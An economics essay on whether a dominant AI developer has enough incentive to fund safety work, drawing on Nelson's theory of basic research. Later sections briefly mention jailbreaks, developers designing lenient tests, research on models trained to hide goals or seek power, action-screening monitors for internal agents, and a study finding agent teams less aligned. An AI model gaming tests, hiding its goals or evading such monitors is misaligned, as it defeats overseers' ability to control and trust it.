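# Does a Dominant AI Developer Capture Enough of the Benefits of Safety Work?

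## The parts of the return on safety work

Safety work on artificial intelligence (AI) is research and precautions that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A company that does this work pays for it but keeps only part of the benefit. The rest goes to rival companies, customers, and people who have no dealings with the company. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. A firm *internalizes* an externality when it bears the cost or receives the benefit itself, for instance because a court makes it pay damages. Economists usually predict that a profit-seeking firm will do less safety work than society would want when most of the benefit goes to others.

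According to one argument, size partly corrects a developer's tendency to spend too little on safety. A dominant developer, meaning one with a large share of the industry's revenue or use, loses more when an accident damages the whole industry. It therefore keeps more of the benefit of preventing accidents and should invest more in preventing them. The argument is modeled on the economist Richard Nelson's 1959 account of why firms spend too little on basic research. Market share changes some parts of the benefit and barely affects others, so judging the argument requires knowing what the benefit consists of.

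### Who gains from a month's delay

Developers sometimes have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after deciding that the model fell short on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes such judgement calls, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Suppose a developer holds back a finished model for one more month of testing. The testers discover that the model sometimes breaks into other companies' systems when it works unsupervised on a customer's computers. The developer fixes the fault and then releases the model.

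*A* is the losses the developer itself avoids through safety work: repairs, refunds and the departure of customers who would have blamed it for a failure. These losses can be large even if only a few customers would leave. For example, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

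Rival developers also gain from a company's safety work. After a bad accident at one company, buyers may lose trust in every AI product and legislators may restrict every developer. Call this industry-wide loss *R*. Anthropic described this risk in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Even if its own models did no harm, Anthropic wrote, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" and sweeping regulation (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). "Frontier" AI means the most capable current systems. A developer with a market share of *s* bears roughly *sR* of the loss, so it gains roughly that much by preventing it.

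Safety work also benefits the companies whose systems the model would have broken into. They are third parties, neither the developer nor its customers, and the harm they escape is *H*. A profit-seeking developer counts only the fraction of *H* that it expects to pay for through lawsuits or settlements, which is its liability share, *l*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. This omission illustrates the externality, because a share prospectus exists to inform investors, and harm to outsiders belongs in it only so far as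 it can become a cost to shareholders.

### The captured fraction

Put the pieces together and the developer's share of the total gain, its *captured fraction*, is:

captured fraction = (A + sR + lH) / (A + R + H)

The top line is what the developer gains from one more unit of safety work, here the month of testing, and the bottom line is what society gains from it. Each capital letter stands for a fall in *expected* loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The two lowercase letters are fractions between zero and one.

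An example with invented numbers illustrates the dominance argument. Suppose a month's delay for safety work lowers the developer's own expected losses by $40 million, the industry-wide loss by $30 million and third-party harm by $30 million. The developer has 40 percent of the market and expects to pay for half of the third-party harm. It therefore gains 40 + 12 + 15 = 67 million dollars of society's $100 million, a captured fraction of 0.67. If the delay costs it $80 million in lost profit and costs nobody else anything, it releases on schedule, even though waiting would benefit society by more than it costs. With 90 percent of the market, the same developer would gain $82 million, so it would wait.

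The effect of market share is also fairly weak. Share enters the formula only through *R*, so ten extra points of share add only three points to the captured fraction in this example. The developer's decision changes only once its share passes 83 percent. Share matters even less when *R* is smaller, or when *H* is much larger than the other terms, as it would be in a catastrophe.

*A* may depend on *s*. A larger developer has more sales to lose after an accident, but it may lose hardly any if its customers have nowhere else to go. The formula also counts every dollar the industry loses as a dollar society loses. That is reasonable for a wasted training run, but wrong when customers move to a rival, because the rival gains what the first developer lost. It is also doubtful for a regulation that costs developers money and protects other people. In the last two cases the denominator should be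 smaller, so the true captured fraction is higher than the formula gives and can exceed one.

If the testers invent a method for finding the fault and rivals copy it, the method also prevents accidents at the rivals' companies. Preventing those accidents counts toward society's gain, but the inventor benefits only by avoiding its share of the industry-wide losses they would have caused. Economists use *appropriability* to mean the degree to which a firm can keep the value of what it discovers.

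A developer that captures only part of the benefit of safety work does not necessarily do too little of it, because it also captures only part of the benefit of its product. Customers usually value a model at more than they pay for it, and they lose that extra value during the month's delay. Suppose the delay in the example cost the developer 60 million dollars in profit and its customers another 60 million in lost use. The developer would still wait, because it would gain 67 million from the safety work, but society as a whole would gain 100 million and lose 120 million. A captured fraction below one therefore implies too little safety work only if the developer bears a larger fraction of the cost than it captures of the benefit. That condition could easily fail for a short delay to a very useful product, but it probably holds when the harms fall mostly on outsiders who never bring a claim.

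### What "dominant" can mean

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes a stock analyst who had never seen a company grow so fast and "be this dominant", but it also describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck-and-neck competitors. "Dominant" can refer to at least four different properties, and a company can have one without the others.

Market share is *s* in the formula, and the argument from industry-wide losses depends on it. Technological breadth is the range of products and fields in which a firm can use a discovery. Nelson's argument needs breadth because a finding that is useless in one product may be useful in another, so the argument does not apply to a firm with a huge share of a single narrow market. A technical lead makes delay less harmful to the developer but does not change the fraction it captures. For example, a developer whose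 model is six months ahead of every rival can spend one of those months on testing and still be ahead. Profitability determines whether a developer can afford safety work when money is short, and whether it could pay for the damage it causes. Lawyers and economists call a firm *judgment-proof* if its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe, and for such a firm *l* is low however strict the law is.

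### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion, according to its amended S-1. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and OpenAI declined to comment. On these figures, Anthropic had about 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue.

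The 63 percent figure is too high an estimate of *s* because the sum leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. The two companies also report revenue differently. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI estimated its annualized revenue at 70 billion dollars, but it turned out to be about 50 billion, according to Business Today. A wider count by The Information found that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 89 percent of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. That figure also overstates the two companies' share of the industry because it excludes Google and Meta, which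 are not start-ups.

Anthropic's lead is also very new. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three dollars for every dollar that Anthropic earned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic went from about a quarter of the pair's revenue to well over half in less than a year. Safety work done now prevents later losses, so the *s* in the formula should be the share a developer expects to have when those losses would occur.

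A different developer leads in usage. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb of browser visits to AI assistants. Clubic's *Claude n’aurait que 7,8% de chances de rattraper ChatGPT d’ici 2037* covers a similar count by the research group OneLittleWeb, and iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) covers one by the marketing agency Graphite that also includes mobile apps.

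| Source and period (2026) | What it counts | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infobae, September | Browser visits | 56.4% | 9.6% | 25.0% |
| Clubic, August | Website visits | 69.1% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*, July–September | Websites and mobile apps | 81.4% | 6.8% | 5% |

OpenAI leads on all three measures, but its lead varies so much that Google looks like a serious competitor on some and not on others. Much of the gap between the counts comes from apps. Graphite counted 61 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, while Similarweb's figure for browsers was 5.9 billion. None of the three counts includes requests that customers' software sends directly to a model, where Anthropic is strong. Anthropic's revenue from customers who pay by use grew by 24.2 billion dollars over the year to September, compared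 with 6.5 billion for subscriptions, according to A News. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable "open" models processed more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. An industry-wide loss is a loss of money, so revenue is the better guide to *s*, and ChatGPT's 81 percent share of visits is a poor one.

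Google is the strongest candidate on breadth because it can use a discovery in search, advertising and cloud computing. Yeni Şafak notes that Anthropic, by contrast, gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. But a single general-purpose model already serves programmers, hospitals and banks, which is arguably a kind of breadth. Whether it counts for Nelson's purposes depends on whether a safety finding is worth more to a firm with many uses for one model or to a firm with many different technologies.

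No developer has held a technical lead for long. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer with such a short lead and such reliance on new models gives up a good deal when it delays a release by a month.

The two companies with the most revenue make little or no profit. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter and an operating loss of 567 million in the third. Its net loss of 104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was 10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to press reports of unpublished accounts. Anthropic has 131.8 billion dollars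 in cash and short-term investments, which would cover a lot of safety work or damages, but it has also committed to about 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

Anthropic is dominant in revenue when compared only with OpenAI, OpenAI is dominant in consumer use, and Google has the best claim to breadth, but no developer has a secure lead.

### Why economists expected one or two winners

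*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2024), gives the standard reason to expect concentration in the market for foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks. Training has a very large fixed cost, each new area of application adds a smaller fixed cost, and each answer costs little. The paper cites an estimate of 630 million dollars for training Google's first Gemini model. That is 63 dollars per customer with ten million customers and 6.30 with a hundred million, so economies of scale let the bigger seller charge less. Korinek and Vipra also expected economies of scope, because one model can correct prose, check code and give health advice. In their figures for 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took 69 percent of spending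 on generative AI, and Google took 7 percent.

Korinek and Vipra describe a much more crowded field in *Concentrating Intelligence*, their revised paper of November 2024. They report that sixteen developers had by then surpassed the original GPT-4, and that users preferred the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55 percent of the time. Prices barely covered running costs. They still saw a tendency towards concentration in the long run.

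Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think AI tends only weakly toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. They concede that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that training an equally good one six months later is cheap. They also argue that having many users no longer helps a developer improve its model and so attract more users. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on well-built practice environments than on user data. They look right about prices so far. The cost of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent from the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data that Yeni Şafak cites, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the third quarter of 2026.

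High revenue shares and falling prices can coexist, and together they make *R* hard to estimate. If competition keeps margins near zero, an industry-wide slump costs developers little current profit, so even a developer that bears a large share of the loss has little incentive to prevent it. Investors evidently expect higher profits in the future, since they valued Anthropic at about 1.5 trillion dollars at its offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Most of what an industry-wide accident could destroy is that expected future profit, and Korinek and Vipra disagree with Goldstein and Salib about how much of it any one developer will own.

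## Why diversified firms capture more of basic research

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson examined how much a country should spend on basic research, which aims to understand something rather than to make a particular product, and why private companies spend less than that. His reasoning also implies that companies with many different products will do the most basic research.

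### From invention to basic research

Nelson began by arguing that a company tries to invent something when it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, and that scientific knowledge lowers the cost. In *The Economics of Invention* (1959), a survey of the literature, he compared inventing without much theory to searching a haystack one handful at a time. Charles Goodyear worked this way when he tried to improve rubber, and so did Thomas Edison when he developed the light bulb. The chemists who developed the contact method of making sulfuric acid had better theory, so they could rule out many alternatives on paper.

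A company might therefore pay for science to invent more cheaply, but only if it expects the missing knowledge to be cheap to get. Albuquerque (2008) highlights this point in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of Nelson's paper. Even a company that sees a large demand for an invention may sensibly put off working on it until the science improves.

Basic research is a poor investment for most companies because nobody can predict what it will find. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weakened culture while studying chicken cholera. The birds fell ill and recovered. Pasteur didn't want to waste them, so he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, and they stayed healthy. He then redirected his research to find out why. Nelson concluded that it is rational to keep the goals of basic research loose, since a researcher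 who sticks to the original goal will miss results like this one.

Useful findings are also hard to own. Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a fact. Much of the value of such knowledge lies in further research, most of which other people will do. A company can keep a finding secret, but a competitor may discover it anyway. Secrecy is also wasteful, because another person could use the knowledge at no extra cost.

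A company with one product will probably have no use for whatever its basic research discovers, but a company with many products is more likely to have one. According to Nelson, this is why the firms that support basic research "have their fingers in many pies."

Some invented numbers show how breadth and market share each enter the calculation. Suppose a project costs $15 million and will produce one finding. The finding will be useful in one of ten fields, all equally likely, and will be worth $100 million to the companies in that field. Competitors copy it freely, so each company gains in proportion to its share of the field. A company's expected return is then:

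expected return = $100 million × (number of fields it is in ÷ 10) × its share of each field

A company that holds all of one field expects $10 million from a project and turns it down, while a company that holds 40 percent of each of five fields expects $20 million and goes ahead.

Market share does matter here, since the second company would expect $30 million if it had 60 percent of each field. But a company in a single field has only a one-in-ten chance of being able to use the finding, however dominant it is there. Neither company captures much of the benefit, so neither would pay for the project if it cost $40 million, even though it would still be well worth doing for society.

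### Nylon

Nelson's survey includes nylon among its case studies. Du Pont, the American chemical company that developed it, had mostly made explosives, and during the First World War it worried that it would be unable to expand after the war. It hired organic chemists and built a laboratory to make synthetic dyes, and by 1921 it had put $20 million into the venture, according to EBSCO's *Carothers Invents Nylon*. So Du Pont was branching out into several kinds of chemistry before it thought of making nylon.

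The chemist Wallace Carothers began basic research on the structure of molecules at Du Pont in 1927, according to Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance*. His group studied how small molecules join into very long chains, and the work produced a synthetic rubber. The Science History Institute's *Wallace Hume Carothers* recounts that soon afterwards his associate Julian Hill, trying to make even longer chains, got a strong, elastic fiber. The early versions melted at low temperatures and dissolved easily in dry-cleaning fluid. Carothers tried a few times to fix this and then gave up. Elmer Bolton, a research manager, encouraged him not to abandon fibers altogether, and when Carothers went back to them he found nylon. Du Pont spent another five years and $27 million on applied research before mass production began in 1939.

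Du Pont could use both the rubber and the fiber, while a company that made only dyes would have had little use for either. Du Pont could also afford the applied research that followed. Still, it didn't capture all the benefits. Time reports that European scientists quickly used Carothers's findings to develop other synthetic fibers.

Nylon is an unusually favorable case for a private company, because the research led to a new material that Du Pont could patent. Carothers's general findings about long molecules were much harder for the company to keep to itself. People also chose this example in hindsight because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often a diversified company pays for basic research and gets nothing it can use.

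### What Nelson thought about size and monopoly

Nelson thought that how much basic research a company does depends on the breadth of its product range rather than its size, although companies with many products are usually large. He also pointed out that a company can make many products without having a monopoly in any of them, and that a monopolist may have a narrow range.

Nelson did see some advantages in monopoly. A company in a competitive market needs to turn its research into a patent quickly or keep it secret, or competitors will use it. A monopolist can hold a finding until it becomes commercially useful. Basic research also takes a long time to produce a return, and companies struggling to survive may be unable to wait. These points are the paper's best support for the argument for dominance, but they concern only how long a company can wait. If a monopolist has one product, the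 finding may still turn out to be useful only to someone else.

Nelson thought that even diversified companies do too little basic research. A profit-seeking laboratory keeps spending on it until the last dollar brings the company just one dollar back. If the research also benefits other people, society gets more than a dollar back from that last dollar. The fact that private laboratories do any basic research is therefore evidence that society should pay for more. This reasoning assumes that public laboratories could do the same research at no greater cost, and that it makes no difference to the public who does it. Nelson admitted that private and public research are not really interchangeable, so he did not consider the proof conclusive.

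Nelson concluded that if a country wanted businesses to do more of its basic research, it would have to accept large companies with a broad range of technologies and near-monopolies in several markets. The alternative was to make basic research a matter of deliberate social policy. He favored doing the research in universities, because academics have reasons to publish quickly, and he suggested that companies in the same industry could share laboratories.

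### Why a company can't simply sell what it finds

An obvious objection to Nelson's argument is that a company with one product has no need to be diversified. If it discovers something useful to another industry, it could sell the discovery to a company in that industry.

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why information is difficult to sell. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. A patent solves this problem because the owner can reveal the discovery and still charge for its use. Without a patent, a diversified company has an advantage because it can pass a finding from one division to another without having to find a buyer.

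A company's breadth matters less where the results of basic research can be patented, because a narrow company can license what it can't use. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson wrote that he still agreed with most of his early work but had been wrong to think nobody could patent such results. Courts say that natural substances and principles are not patentable, but the line between natural and artificial is blurry. Nearly a century before Nelson's paper, an American court upheld a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline is never pure in nature. Inventors later used similar reasoning to patent proteins and isolated genes, though the US Supreme Court ruled out patents on isolated natural genes in 2013. Nelson thought that patents on science were bad for progress, since many people need to work from the same findings.

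Nelson also changed his mind about how aimless basic research is. He had studied the history of the transistor at Bell Laboratories, where William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to the theory. Nelson came to think that a lot of basic research starts from practical puzzles like this. Such research is common in medicine and computer science. If so, a company can choose basic research that is likely to help with its own products, and a narrow company's odds are better than the one in ten in the example above.

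By 2006 he also had a deeper objection to such calculations, which was that researchers often can't even imagine the path their work will take, let alone assign a probability to it. That makes it hard for anyone, including the company's own managers, to say how much breadth is worth. But a broad company still has the advantage of many places where a surprise might be useful.

### Do broad companies do more basic research?

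Link and Long tested this claim in a 1981 paper, whose title calls it "Nelson's diversification hypothesis." Much more detailed data have since become available from France, where the government asks companies how much they spend on basic and on applied research.

*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2013) analyzed 13,708 annual records of French companies from 2000 to 2006. It found that, as Nelson predicted, companies active in more industries did more basic research relative to applied research, even after adjusting for the number of employees. The measure of breadth is crude because it uses the broadest categories in the standard classification of industries. For example, a chemical company that added a line of fibers might not count as more diversified.

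Akcigit and colleagues then built a model of the whole economy to estimate how much benefit companies fail to capture. In the model, applied research improves products in one industry, while basic research can also lead to innovations in other industries. A company that operates in several industries can keep more of those benefits, so the economists inferred the size of the benefits from how much more basic research such companies do. They estimated that companies fail to internalize 89 percent of the spillovers from basic research across industries, and that the resulting welfare loss is equivalent to 3.6 percentage points of consumption.

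The 89 percent covers only benefits that cross from one industry to another, so it doesn't directly give the fraction of benefits that companies capture. But it suggests that existing diversified companies solve only a small part of the problem. The model's remedy is mostly to change the kind of research companies do. They already do too much applied research, partly because they compete to replace each other's products, and an equal subsidy for all research would encourage more of it. The best policy in the model pays for 50 percent of basic research and only 14 percent of applied research.

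These estimates depend on the assumption that breadth leads companies to do basic research. It could also work the other way around, since a company whose laboratory discovers something unexpected may enter a new industry to sell it. If that happens often, the model probably overstates how much basic research in one industry is worth in the others. The model also can't be used to study the effect of market share. Companies in it differ in how many products they have, but the company with the best technology for a product is always its only producer.

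### When competitors use the research

Nelson treats benefits to other companies as gains that the researching company misses. But the company can also lose customers if a competitor uses its research to make a better product.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, investigated this with data on 3,807 listed American manufacturers that published about 800,000 scientific articles between 1980 and 2015. They took citations of a company's articles in its own patents as a sign that it was using its research, and citations in competitors' patents as a sign that the research had leaked to them.

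Their theory starts with a company that does research and a competitor that doesn't. Research makes it cheaper for the company to innovate, but it may also make it cheaper for the competitor. The company should keep adding research until, for the last unit:

saving on its own innovation = cost of the research + profit lost because the competitor innovates more

In this theory, leaks make the company less valuable. They also reduce its research if neither company changes its plans in response to the other. If the companies do respond to each other, leaks could either increase or reduce research, and which one happens has to be determined from data.

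Companies published more when their own patents used the science and less when competitors' patents did. A company's articles also added more to its market value if the company used them and less if its competitors did. Arora and colleagues don't claim these relationships are causal, although they tried to get closer to cause and effect by using tax credits that changed how much competitors patented. Citations by competitors grew faster than companies' citations of their own work over the period, which may help explain why research has become a smaller part of corporate research and development. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) concluded that companies are likely to cut research's share further as they become more sensitive to competitors using their science.

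Less harm from leaks is the most promising reason a larger market share might lead to more basic research. A company with no competitors loses no sales when its research leaks, so the last term in the equation is zero. A company that is merely dominant may have fewer competitors, but it also has more profit for one of them to take, so its losses from leaks could be smaller or larger. Arora and colleagues measured who used the research, but didn't test whether a larger market share reduced the harm from leaks.

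Xerox, which their paper mentions, illustrates the difference between market share and breadth. It dominated the photocopier market when it opened its Palo Alto Research Center in 1970, and the laboratory became one of the most inventive of the decade. Xerox made a lot of money from the laser printer, which was close to its main business. But it failed to commercialize many of the laboratory's other discoveries, and Apple, Microsoft and 3Com often benefited instead. Its dominance in photocopiers helped very little with inventions for personal computers.

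Knowledge may spread to competitors less easily than this suggests. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies respond little or not at all to abstract advances in public science, though they do benefit from university-trained people. A published finding may be of little use to a competitor with nobody who understands it. In that case, the company that made the finding keeps more of its value than Nelson thought, whether or not the company is diversified.

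### Market share on its own

The claim that market power encourages research comes more from the economists Joseph Schumpeter and, later, John Kenneth Galbraith than from Nelson. They argued that modern technology is so costly and risky that only large companies with secure profits can develop it. In 1962, Arrow gave a reason to expect the opposite. A monopolist gains less than a newcomer from inventing a better process, because the new profits partly replace profits the monopolist was already making.

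Kelly (1970), in *The Influences of Firm Size and Market Structure on the Research Efforts*, separated market share from diversification, as this question requires. Most companies report their sales as one total, so their share of each market is hard to determine. Kelly worked at the US Federal Trade Commission and could use its unpublished figures on companies' 1950 sales in narrow product classes. He compared the number of research staff per thousand employees at 181 large companies that did research.

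More diversified companies had more research staff. Market share made no significant difference, and neither did size among companies that were already large. Companies got most of the benefit of diversification from a moderate range of products, and the range mattered most when the products were technically related. There was weaker evidence that research was highest in markets where the four largest companies had between 50 and 60 percent of sales, and lower in more concentrated markets. Scherer (1965) had reached a similar view of market power from patent data, writing that any benefit to patented invention was "a very modest effect indeed."

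Neither study measured basic research separately. Kelly counted everyone working in research and development, and most of that work is usually development. In 2018, only about a fifth of the $337 billion that American businesses spent on research and development went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*. Patents are an even worse guide to basic research if Nelson was right that its results are often unpatentable. An effect that isn't statistically significant among 181 companies could also still exist.

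There is fairly good evidence that breadth increases the private return to basic research, but only weak evidence that a large market share does. A larger share could still raise the return for a company that is already broad, as it did in the numerical example, or for one that would otherwise lose a lot of business to competitors who copied it. But we can't conclude from Nelson's paper that a dominant company will do more basic research, on AI safety or anything else, without first showing that the company has many uses for what it might find.

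## How much of its safety research a developer can use or keep

An AI developer can have many uses for a safety finding even if AI is its only business, because a method that makes a general-purpose model safer usually helps in every product built on it. Nelson's companies needed a wide range of products because they couldn't tell which one a finding would suit. An AI developer is less sure whether a method will work at all than which product it would suit. Having a range of technologies still helps a little. For example, Google's parent company also owns the robotaxi firm Waymo, so it could use research on handling unfamiliar situations in cars as well as in chatbots.

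A method's value to a developer depends mostly on how many people use its models. Suppose a method costs $20 million to develop and saves an average of $1 per customer in refunds and repairs. It would be worth funding for a developer with 50 million customers but not for one with 10 million. The larger developer has this advantage even if rivals can copy the method. But the advantage applies only to harm that costs the developer money, and some kinds of safety research prevent much more of that harm than others.

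### Methods that also improve the product

The clearest commercial success in safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict the person's choices and scored the robot's movements, and the robot learned to move in ways that scored highly. Developers later used the same method to train language models, asking people to compare answers instead of clips.

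Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started as a safety technique but also made models much more helpful, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). Before this training, a language model just continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year it released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF.

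Rivals copied RLHF from the published papers, and customers gained from each copy. OpenAI still profited because the method made its own product worth buying.

That profit gave developers little reason to work on the harder part of the problem, which researchers call *scalable oversight*. People can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, and this gets worse as models become more capable. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticize each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques like RLHF that already work, because speculative ones like debate would take years to pay off.

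### Safeguards, tests and interpretability

Misuse safeguards stop people from using a model to do harm. Some make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its rules. Others use unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A developer can use a safeguard wherever it offers the model, and avoids some bad publicity by doing so. Rivals can copy the general idea, but developers have good reason to keep the details private because attackers would study them too.

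If rivals copy a safeguard, potential victims of attacks benefit most. If only one developer uses it, attackers may simply switch to another developer's chatbot. This can happen even if the first developer has most of the market, because attackers need only one unprotected model.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can use the same test on each new model, and rivals who get the questions can easily use it too. A developer loses few sales by sharing a test, because hardly anyone picks a chatbot for the tests its developer wrote. But a company gains from an easy test, and Delaney and colleagues point out that developers may prefer to design the tests themselves so that their own models are less likely to fail. They suggest that governments and philanthropists should support testing regardless of how much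 companies do.

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to try to understand what it is doing. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to concepts such as unsafe code and deception. They could change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening them. Anthropic published the method, so rivals could try it, but each would have to search its own models for the patterns.

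Interpretability research might help engineers build better models, but nobody knows which improvements it will lead to. Most customers won't notice it. Delaney and colleagues thought it would help more with hiring, because technical people can recognize good work. They also noted that Anthropic had produced 12 of the interpretability papers they found, so interest in the field may come from that company's history and values rather than from an incentive all developers share.

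### Systems that do not exist yet

Some safety research concerns dangers that mostly lie in the future, such as AI systems that try to gain power or hide their goals. Researchers can study these by deliberately training a small model to misbehave and then testing which techniques fix it. This work brings a developer little commercial benefit and may even hurt it, because the results could alarm the public or lead to new regulation. A court may also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research showed that its products might be unsafe. Since this work can leave the developer worse off even when it is valuable to everyone else, a larger market share could make the developer less willing to do it.

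Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The companies published the most papers in areas where the research had a commercial use.

| Research | Papers | Main use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and honesty | 34 | Better answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Hiring; ideas for better models |
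| Robustness and unlearning | 12 | Fewer embarrassing failures; use in riskier settings |
| Safety tests | 9 | Satisfying regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking, deliberately misaligned models, new designs that are safe from the start, interacting AI systems, control of untrusted AI | 6 | Little at the time |

The counts leave out unpublished work, so they probably understate research on safeguards in particular. They are also old, but the pattern seems to have lasted. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that companies still tend to focus on alignment (making models act as intended) and pre-release testing, and pay less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use.

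Some of the neglected subjects have since become more useful to developers. None of the 80 papers covered *control*, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screened every action before an agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them went to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases its computing needs by about 20 percent.

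Delaney and colleagues also found no papers specifically on the safety of interacting AI systems, and they didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to write them. But Anthropic has since published a study which found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. Developers now run such teams themselves, so they have a reason to find out what goes wrong. Market incentives can evidently encourage this kind of research once the systems exist, but they are much weaker in the years before that.

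### What developers spend

Developers reveal little about how much money or staff they devote to safety research. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic gave no spending figure in its draft prospectus but said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that total doesn't separate out safety researchers.

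The best available figure is for computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, The Business Times reports. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability research, so the true shares could be higher. Under that rule, a new technique like RLHF might not count as safety research. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models, so these percentages don't measure the total effort.

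These numbers cover one week at one company, which measured them itself. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside. Testing whether market share or breadth is associated with more safety research would require the same figures from a smaller developer and a more diversified one.

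In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. The team meant to use it lasted less than a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions this pledge and a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Both would be hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell safety research from capability research.

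Competition seems to pull research toward current products. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research and said such work still got most of its computing power. The dispute was about long-term research in general, so it is weak evidence about safety research. But The Irish Times attributes the change to pressure from Google and Anthropic, which a company with a secure lead would feel less.

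### Publishing or keeping a method secret

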